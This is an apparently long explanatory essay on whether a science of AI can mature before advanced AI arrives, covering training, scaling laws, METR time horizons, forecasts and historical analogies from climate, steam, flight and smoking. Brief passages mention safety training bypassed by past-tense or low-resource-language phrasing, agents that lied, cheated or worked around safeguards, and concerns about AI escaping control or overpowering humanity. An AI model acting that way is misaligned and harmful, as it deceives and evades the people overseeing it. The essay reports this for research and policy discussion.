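# Can a Science of Advanced AI Mature in Time?

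## What a mature science of AI would be, and how fast the systems are changing

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Today's best-known systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are large neural networks, which engineers produce by a process called training. Training works remarkably well, but nobody can fully explain the systems it produces. A mature science of AI would let engineers predict how a system will behave before they train it, correct it during training, and design it to have chosen properties. No such science exists yet, but companies keep releasing stronger systems and governments have to decide what to do about them. Whether the science can mature in time depends on how hard AI is to understand, how quickly it changes, and what the science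 has to be in time for.

### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a very long calculation. Text goes in, coded as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Researchers call the multipliers weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. In a language model, the output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or fragment of a word that could come next.

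At the start the weights are random and the probabilities are worthless. Training improves them by repeating one small step an enormous number of times. A program feeds the network a passage of text and looks up the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. It turns this into a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.25 for the right word costs about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

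new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The process then repeats with the next passage. Once the network is good at this, developers usually train it further, on people's judgements of its answers or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the network did in attempts that earned a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the attempts.

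The makers choose the network's layout and size, the text, the penalty and the step size, but they do not write the weights that produce its behaviour. If a spreadsheet gives a wrong total, its author can look for the faulty formula, whereas a developer whose model gives a wrong answer has to look through billions of numbers that no person chose.

This ignorance is odd because nothing is hidden. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that neural networks are software, so mathematics and code specify them completely. AI researchers don't have to worry, as physicists do, about whether their equations match the physical world. Prediction fails because the networks are so hard to understand. They have a huge number of parameters inside deeply nested functions, and real-world data are too messy to fit the clean assumptions that mathematicians need for their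 proofs.

### Predicting, intervening, designing

In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose judging a science's progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before because it requires everything the earlier ones did.

Predicting training means forecasting a property of a model from how its training is set up, ideally before the run begins. Developers can already do this for the loss. A scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier runs, predicts the final average loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Companies use these formulas to plan expensive runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. But developers can't infer from a low loss whether the model will be honest, biased, or good at chemistry. Researchers have learned to predict results on some tests of ability, but they still can't predict most of the properties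 people care about.

Intervening means noticing partway through training that a model is developing in an undesirable way, and changing its course. For example, if a model were beginning to memorise sensitive text, its developers could change the remaining training data before the memorisation set in, provided they could predict it. Earlier work led by Biderman gives some hope of this, since partly trained copies of a model are a better guide than smaller, fully trained models to what the finished model will memorise.

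Designing is the most demanding, since it means choosing a property in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that, when asked for a person in a given profession, should draw a woman as often as women hold that job in official US statistics. Training it on pictures with that same share of women does not achieve this, and neither does any other current training method. OpenAI faced a similar problem when its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". It added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the bias inside the model.

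Biderman and colleagues note that the three abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it. A researcher could fit a curve to past runs, or try recipes until one worked, without learning why it worked. The difference matters most when the next model is unlike the last, because a fitted curve does not show where it will stop fitting. By this standard, AI has one well-developed area, the prediction of loss. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn would have called the field as a whole pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share concepts, methods and standards of proof.

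### Theory, evidence of risk, and assurance

People who want "the science" before they act may be asking for different things. A theory of how models work would explain why certain kinds of training produce certain kinds of behaviour, including in models nobody has built yet.

Evidence about a particular risk is a much more modest achievement than a mature science. Researchers have found, for example, that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may comply when the user phrases the request in the past tense or in a language with little text online. Anyone can check a finding like that and act on it without a theory.

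Assurance is a judgement that a given model, with its safeguards, is acceptably safe for a given use. A theory would help with that judgement but would not be enough to make it, just as a sound theory of flight is not enough to certify a particular aircraft. Nguyen makes a related distinction between epistemic rigour, which establishes scientific knowledge, and operational rigour, which makes systems perform reliably in practice, and argues that modern AI has prioritised operational rigour.

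Evidence of risk, assurance about a particular model, and a general theory have different timetables. A legislator deciding whether to require outside audits mostly needs evidence of risk, which can come from a few weeks of testing. A company deciding whether to release a model needs assurance about that model. The theory will take the longest, and the wait most affects anyone who wants to build systems with guaranteed properties.

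### In time for what?

One deadline is the arrival of AI that automates AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human involvement. The trouble begins well before that point. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if AI does a large share of the work, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of it, so each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build another. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

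A second deadline is the arrival of systems whose failures nobody can correct. Engineers normally improve a design by finding out why earlier versions failed, which works only while people can still build the next one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expects that systems produced by an AI-driven research loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones, which quotes her in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), adds that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested. If she is right about what is possible, researchers will need to understand such systems before the first one exists, because no one could learn from its failure and try again.

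Policy sets the remaining deadline. Requirements for independent auditing of AI companies are slowly taking shape in US state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Once agencies and industries have grown up around a law, changing course is slow and costly, even when better knowledge becomes available. The schedule for official advice is also a constraint. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence for policymakers backed by 30 countries, needed an update between yearly editions.

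Whether a discovery comes in time depends on which of these it is for. A theory finished in 2035 would come too late for the auditing laws of the next few years, but it might still come before a system that nobody can correct, if such systems turn out to be hard to build.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The most quoted measure of pace is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

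P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person takes, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months from 2019 to 2025. A four-month figure is now also in use, for instance in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both may be in use because growth has sped up. In Lee's figures, the horizon doubled about every six months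 from GPT-4 to o1 and every three to four months from o1 to Opus 4.6. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year, and with a four-month doubling time it grows eightfold.

The evidence for the recent speed-up is uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

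On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remains exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but the models' judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

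A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR examined during an 11-week investigation inside the company that ended in October 2026. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in METR's overall judgement, the pace on well-defined tasks has nearly doubled, though the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

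If that estimate is right, Anthropic is at or near its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, which it said in August it had not reached. But the evidence has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most useful, and METR warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the finding very seriously, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds unreleased Anthropic models.

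High scores also don't always carry over to useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasters who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive are often predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes AGI as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance across a meaningful range of tasks. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* uses two stricter milestones: superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do all digital tasks.

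| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2025 | AGI, as Observer describes it | Plausible by 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | The same | 2029 to 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, its director, autumn 2026, in Mother Jones | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superintelligence that fully automates AI research | Somewhat under a 50% chance in 2027 |
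| OpenAI's target, in The Indian Express | An AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates several years later after judging that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected. Within nine months Kokotajlo was back at 2027. Cotra, by contrast, guessed early in 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

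The case for a slower arrival depends on what kind of work AI can really do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than those assumed in the forecasts. He also finds that the gap is widening. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

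Naam's evidence weakens the inference from test scores to imminent superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence against the nearer deadline. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, where results are fairly easy to check. Faster progress there could shorten the time available to study each model, even if AI remained poor at choosing what to research. Mowshowitz concludes that, whichever forecast is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

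## How long established understanding has taken in other fields

Most forecasts for the decisive events in AI fall between 2027 and the early 2030s, so the science has about five years to mature if they are right. Other fields have usually taken longer. How much longer depends on what counts as the start of a field and what counts as maturity, and people who cite the history of science in arguments about AI often leave both vague.

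### From a first observation to agreement

A field that reaches settled understanding typically goes through five stages. Someone notices a phenomenon, people build instruments to measure it, and they find regularities in the measurements. A theory then explains those regularities and predicts new ones, and eventually most specialists accept it. Climate science went through all five stages, but in a different order.

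In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall built an apparatus to measure how much heat radiation various gases absorb. Carbon dioxide absorbed a lot, and oxygen and nitrogen almost none. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. (Today's best estimate is about 3.) He was mainly trying to explain the ice ages. Climate science therefore had the beginnings of a theory of warming before anyone had measured a rise in either carbon dioxide or temperature.

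Progress then stalled. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported that changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube hardly changed how much heat the tube absorbed. Many specialists concluded that the carbon dioxide in the air was already blocking all the heat it could. They were wrong, because heat escapes to space from high, thin air, where extra carbon dioxide still makes a difference, but the objection remained influential until the 1950s. Charles Keeling began precise measurements of carbon dioxide in the air in 1958 and soon showed that it was rising. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald built the first convincing computer model of the warming in 1967. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Jule Charney, judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United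 Nations body that reviews the evidence for governments, published its first assessment in 1990.

For about half of the 94 years from Arrhenius to the IPCC, few people studied the question, and many of those who knew of it believed a mistaken answer. Researchers spent part of the remaining time waiting for computers and for carbon dioxide to build up.

Confirming a prediction can be slow too. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something had to pollinate it, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. His reasoning was sound, but more than four decades passed before anyone found the moth and could show it to a sceptic.

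Even after scientists agree on a theory, their understanding may be incomplete. Biderman and colleagues point out that a deeper theory can explain a quantity that another theory takes as basic. Temperature, for example, can be a basic quantity in a theory of heat or a measure of how particles move. The date when scientists "understood" heat therefore depends on which of those theories we choose.

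### Kuhn and the pre-paradigmatic argument

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how a field gets started. A paradigm here means an achievement so impressive that researchers model their own work on it, as physicists once did with Newton's mechanics. In a field without a paradigm, every writer has to start again from the foundations. Rival schools study different phenomena by different methods, and every fact seems to matter because nobody knows which ones do. Kuhn's examples include research on electricity in the early eighteenth century, before Benjamin Franklin's work gave most experimenters a common starting point.

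Once researchers share a paradigm, they can stop arguing about foundations and solve puzzles within it, which Kuhn called normal science. Some results don't fit the paradigm, and if enough of them accumulate, the field may enter a crisis and adopt a new paradigm. This can change which questions researchers ask as well as which answers they accept.

Some AI safety researchers draw a pessimistic conclusion from this. They think their field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has yet to find its first paradigm. First paradigms in other sciences were also usually poor at answering the questions that later generations considered fundamental. A first theory of what makes a system an agent, for example, might be little help in determining whether an advanced system will stay under control. The field would then need a second paradigm, and perhaps a third. Each paradigm grows out of the failures of the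 one before, so two that took 30 years each would take 60 years in total. These researchers therefore think it would be reckless to rely on completing a theory before advanced AI arrives.

In later work, Kuhn listed the marks of a good theory, which Biderman and colleagues divide into six: it makes accurate predictions, doesn't contradict itself, fits with other accepted theories, explains more than the facts it was built to explain, makes few independent assumptions, and opens up new research. They find that judging most AI research by these standards makes little sense, since most of it doesn't try to produce theories of that kind. This is good evidence that AI lacks a paradigm, but it doesn't indicate how long the field will take to develop one.

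The argument's estimate of how long a science takes to mature relies on Kuhn's history, which critics say is a set of chosen cases. He drew mostly on physics, astronomy and chemistry, and on episodes that suited his scheme. A proper test would define "paradigm" and "normal science" strictly enough for two historians to agree on when each began, then check whether fields since the 1960s have followed the pattern. Without such a test, the estimate of "decades per paradigm" is an impression drawn from some of the most dramatic episodes in science.

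Critics also doubt that AI safety is much like physics. Physicists could disagree about what counted as an explanation, while people who work on AI safety largely agree that they want a powerful system that is good for humanity and are confused about how to get it. That makes the Apollo programme look like a better comparison than the Copernican revolution. But Apollo's engineers took eight years to reach the Moon even though they already had a theory of motion that was nearly three centuries old. They did not get that theory by agreeing on a goal, and AI researchers won't get one that way either.

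A better objection is that a science of AI agents may resemble biology, with no short list of elegant laws. Researchers would understand the broad outline well enough to discuss it fairly early, but would take a long time to work out the mechanisms. This weakens the idea that nothing useful can happen before there is a grand theory. It helps less with designing a system that has guaranteed properties, because the guarantees would depend on those mechanisms.

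### Four cases and their dates

Climate, steam power, flight and smoking are natural examples for this argument, and each has a familiar pair of dates. The table lists those dates, along with a shorter and a longer interval that a historian could also defend.

| Case | Familiar dates | A shorter interval | A longer interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and warming | Arrhenius, 1896, to first IPCC report, 1990: **94 years** | Keeling's measurements, 1958, to Charney's panel, 1979: **21** | Tyndall, 1859, to the IPCC calling human influence "unequivocal", 2021: **162** |
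| Steam engines and thermodynamics | Newcomen's engine, 1712, to Clausius's theory of heat, 1850: **138** | Carnot's analysis, 1824, to Clausius, 1850: **26** | Newcomen, 1712, to Clausius's naming of entropy, 1865: **153** |
| Powered flight and aerodynamics | The Wrights' wind tunnel, 1901, to Prandtl's mature theory, 1923: **22** | The Wrights, 1901, to Prandtl's first paper on drag, 1904: **3** | Cayley's design for a fixed-wing aircraft, 1799, to Prandtl, 1923: **124** |
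| Smoking and lung cancer | First large studies, 1950, to the US Surgeon General's report, 1964: **14** | The same studies, 1950, to the British Medical Research Council's verdict, 1957: **7** | Müller's study in Germany, 1939, to the Surgeon General, 1964: **25** |
| Average | **67** | **14** | **116** |

Changing the dates used for the same cases moves the average from 14 years to 116. None of the alternative dates is unreasonable, so an estimate that understanding takes "about 70 years" depends on several choices about which dates to use.

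The cases also end at different stages. The steam and flight cases end when someone produces a theory, but the climate and smoking cases end when an official body announces that the experts agree. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, against 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. Other researchers kept finding a large difference, and this evidence persuaded most specialists within 14 years, even though tobacco companies disputed it. Researchers didn't show until 1996 that a chemical in smoke damages a cancer-preventing gene at the same points where lung tumours carry mutations, so the smoking case lasts 46 years instead of 14 if it ends with a mechanism.

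Steam went the other way round, with more than a century of use before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and James Watt later made them far more economical. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could possibly get out of a given amount of heat. He reasoned partly from the false idea that heat is a fluid, but he reached the right kind of answer: the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero,

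greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

An engine running between boiling water at 373 kelvins and a condenser at 303 could turn at most 19% of its heat into work, whatever its design. In 1850, Rudolf Clausius made the reasoning behind this limit sound by reconciling it with the discovery that heat and work can turn into each other. Engine builders could not have learned the limit by tinkering with one engine, because it applies to all engines, including those not yet designed. A mature science of AI would have to provide similarly general knowledge.

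Biderman and colleagues use flight as an example. The earliest designers adjusted wings and control surfaces by trial and error. The Wright brothers did better by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel and tabulating the results, and they flew in 1903 without a full theory. Biderman and colleagues say that flight became a predictable branch of engineering only with modern aerodynamics, for which they cite a 1923 work by the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl. They see the same pattern in medicine before germ theory and in behaviourist psychology, where people intervened successfully without knowing the causes. They infer that such periods end when someone works out the mechanism.

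This reading of flight is reasonable, but careful measurement was enough for the Wrights to get an aircraft off the ground, which suggests that progress does not have to wait for theory. People can therefore build a powerful technology, and come to depend on it, long before they can explain it.

In the study of flight, physicists had the exact equations for the flow of a fluid with friction by 1845, but they could not solve them for a wing. The simpler equations without friction gave the absurd result that a body moving steadily through the air meets no resistance. In 1904, 59 years after the exact equations, Prandtl found a useful simplification by treating friction as important only in a thin layer next to the surface. Neural networks are in a similar position, since their code specifies them completely and researchers still can't predict most of what they do. Having an exact description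 helps, but it is not a reason to expect understanding to follow quickly.

### What famous cases leave out

All four cases are famous, and the climate and smoking cases are famous partly because they were slow. People who want to illustrate delay are more likely to cite them than nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 and physicists explained in outline within weeks. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had published a detailed theory by September 1939. Understanding stomach ulcers took longer. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium in patients' stomachs in the early 1980s, when the settled belief was that stress and acid caused ulcers, and an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. For the ozone layer, 14 years passed between the 1974 warning about the gases in spray cans and refrigerators and the 1988 expert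 report that confirmed the damage.

Suppose these cases count as 1, 12 and 14 years. Adding them to the four familiar cases in the table lowers the average from 67 years to 42, and the median (the middle value when sorted) from 58 to 14. The added cases were picked for being quicker, so the larger sample is no fairer, but it shows how easily a different choice of anecdotes could turn "decades or centuries" into "a decade or so".

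Famous cases can also mislead in the opposite direction, because they are all solved problems and leave out the ones that have taken longest. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and researchers still don't fully agree on how they cause unconsciousness. In 1986, physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and there is still no accepted theory of how they work. These waits have lasted 180 and 40 years so far. Counting them at their present length brings the average of the nine cases back up to at least 57 years. The science of advanced AI could turn out to be another problem that takes this long.

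### Why science excludes weak evidence

Part of the delay is deliberate. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, makes this argument in a 2026 essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, with the subtitle *Will we agree about AI risks in time?* She compares science to a court. A jury may not hear that the defendant seemed shifty, or that a neighbour heard a rumour about where he was, although a sensible person would take both into account. Scientists also refuse to count certain kinds of evidence and argument. As a result, science gets to the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some far-sighted people actually have. Arrhenius is her example: she puts something like a scientific consensus about eighty years after his estimate. (For that history she refers readers to an answer from ChatGPT, so the eighty years is a rough figure.)

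The cost of the rule, and its purpose, are easiest to see with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for changing one's mind in response to evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If a sceptic gives a claim odds of 1 to 100 and a sympathiser gives it even odds, weak evidence with a ratio of 3 takes the sceptic to about 3% and the sympathiser to 75%, so they still disagree. Evidence with a ratio of 10,000 takes both to 99% or above. Cotra thinks science is at its best when it finds evidence strong enough that people can agree whatever they believed at the start.

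But weak evidence accumulates. Five independent pieces, each with a ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, which would move even the sceptic to about 71%. A community that discards each piece for being weak never makes that update. If all five pieces come from one rumour, however, the combined ratio is still 3, and someone with a stake in the answer can easily miss that or pretend not to notice. Cotra points out that nobody can check scientists' personal virtue on a large scale. It is much easier to check whether researchers announced their hypothesis before collecting the data, whether others could repeat the result and whether independent experts reviewed it.

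She therefore sympathizes with a 2024 argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. She has more sympathy for it than most people who share her fears, though she strongly disagrees with the newsletter's view of the danger itself. She guesses that governments that cared less about scientific standards would be more likely to adopt vaccine bans and other destructive policies than well-designed AI rules. She also says that looser rules of evidence in court would probably make it easier for the state to punish people it found inconvenient.

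Even so, she believes that with AI this caution carries "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down a little. METR's attempt to study the tools of late 2025 failed because participants were so unwilling to risk having to work without AI that some dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on.

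Cotra is still fairly hopeful, because she thinks scientific consensus could be "dragged along at the speed of AI". People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and those arguments are now over. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards to finish a task. She doubts the evidence will ever be as solid as it is for tobacco or greenhouse gases, but thinks it could become solid enough, soon enough, to support serious technical standards.

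Her examples support only part of this hope. The old arguments ended because companies did the disputed things and everyone could see it. Reports of agents cheating can accumulate in the same way. The central dispute, however, is whether much more capable systems would escape human control. An escape would settle that as plainly, but everybody wants to prevent one. So scientists will have to reason from weaker systems to stronger ones, the kind of inference their norms make them slowest to accept.

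Faster research may not lead to faster agreement on the right answer. In *How AI could slow scientific progress*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the common assumption that putting AI into every step of research will speed science up. They argue that AI may prolong a field's reliance on flawed paradigms. The climate case gives their worry some weight, because many more papers in 1910 would not have helped if researchers had all accepted Ångström's mistake.

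### A forecast for AI

This history doesn't give much of a forecast for AI, because the date depends on which average is used and when the science of AI began. The starting point could be 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network; 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin; or 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adding the 67-year average from the table to these years gives a mature science in 2025 (already past), 2079 or 2089. Adding the 14-year median from the longer list to the later two gives 2026 or 2036.

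The causes of delay are more informative than the averages, and some of those causes hardly apply to AI. Climate scientists had to wait for the atmosphere to change, and cancer researchers had to wait for smokers to fall ill. AI researchers can train a small model in days, copy it exactly and run the same test on it thousands of times. Checking a prediction like Darwin's might take a week instead of four decades if it concerned a small neural network. AI is also in no danger of being neglected as Arrhenius's idea was.

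Other causes of delay still apply to AI. AI researchers can share a mistaken belief as easily as climate scientists did, and, as in aerodynamics, they already have the equations but need to find a usable simplification of them. They also face a difficulty absent from all four cases, because the AI systems they study this year may be obsolete by the time they agree about them, while carbon dioxide absorbed heat in 1990 exactly as it had in 1896.

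This history suggests that a complete theory within five years is unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out. Of the seven solved cases, only fission was explained that quickly by the usual dating, and physicists already had a model of the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid that they could apply immediately. AI researchers have no comparable theory ready to apply.

The prospects are better for agreement about particular dangers. Specialists accepted the causes of lung cancer, ulcers and ozone loss in 12 to 14 years, and they accepted the cause of lung cancer decades before anyone worked out the mechanism. If agreement about AI's dangers took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT, it would come between 2034 and 2036. To reach the consensus Cotra hopes for by 2029, scientists would have to agree about the risks of AI roughly twice as fast as they agreed about cigarettes.

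## What can be predicted and explained about AI systems today

History gives little reason to expect a complete theory of AI within five years, but researchers can already forecast a few properties of a model before they train it and trace some of the steps by which a trained model reaches an answer. The table roughly grades the main lines of research, using the three abilities that Biderman and colleagues propose as criteria.

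| Research | Predict | Intervene | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Average loss, and scores on some tests | Developers notice early when a run is going wrong | A good balance between model size and data |
| Transfer of training settings | The best step size for a large model | No | Efficient training, but no particular behaviour |
| Training dynamics, the study of how abilities form during training | A few abilities in small models | In small experiments | Not yet |
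| Learning mechanics, a proposed mathematical theory of training | A lot about simplified networks, little about large ones | Not yet | Some better training methods |
| Interpretability | Very little before training | On finished models, by changing their internal signals | Not yet |

Most of the successes concern how well training will go, and very few concern how the trained system will behave, which is mainly what people worried about AI want to know.

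### Predicting the loss

The best predictions in AI are about the loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the word that really came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted the results to a short formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of past runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents a and b set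 how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. Both are about a third, so halving the first extra loss takes roughly eight times as many parameters, and halving the second takes roughly eight times as much data.

Hoffmann's team used their results to build a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later published better constants for the formula. Putting Chinchilla's numbers into their version gives

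L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, Chinchilla would typically give the right token a probability of about 14%. By the same formula, a perfect predictor would give it only about 16%. Doubling both the parameters and the data would lower the loss to 1.940 and take about four times as much computation.

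Developers can use the formula to decide how to spend a fixed budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as much data for the same money. The best balance comes where the gain from a slightly larger model equals the cost of having slightly less data:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.0283 and the right side is 0.0275, so its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was close to ideal. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same amount of computing but had four times as many parameters and was trained on roughly a quarter of the data. The formula predicts a loss of 1.992 for such a model, about 1% higher than Chinchilla's.

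### How later researchers corrected the formula

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and two other methods in the same paper supported 20. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. Their new constants gave a ratio of about 20.

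One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it had found the best constants. The same mistake made the results look far too precise. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500.

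The main recommendation has survived. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent reconstruction from the same paper's charts, which gave a range more than forty times as wide as the original but again supported increasing parameters and data at the same rate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the paper was also unclear about how many parameters its models had, with possible errors of up to 15.2%. When they repeated the fit under three interpretations of the parameter counts, the best ratio stayed at around 20. Others found mistakes in a published quantitative claim and the part that matters held up, which is roughly how a working science should look.

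Predictions about much larger models are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those chosen by the standard method. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of the resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

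Some of this disagreement came from poor fitting, which researchers can correct. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also constructed an artificial data set in which two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, still differed by a factor of about 75. Long extrapolations can still work. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. However, a good fit to small runs doesn't show whether a particular extrapolation will succeed.

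### Why average loss does not predict particular abilities

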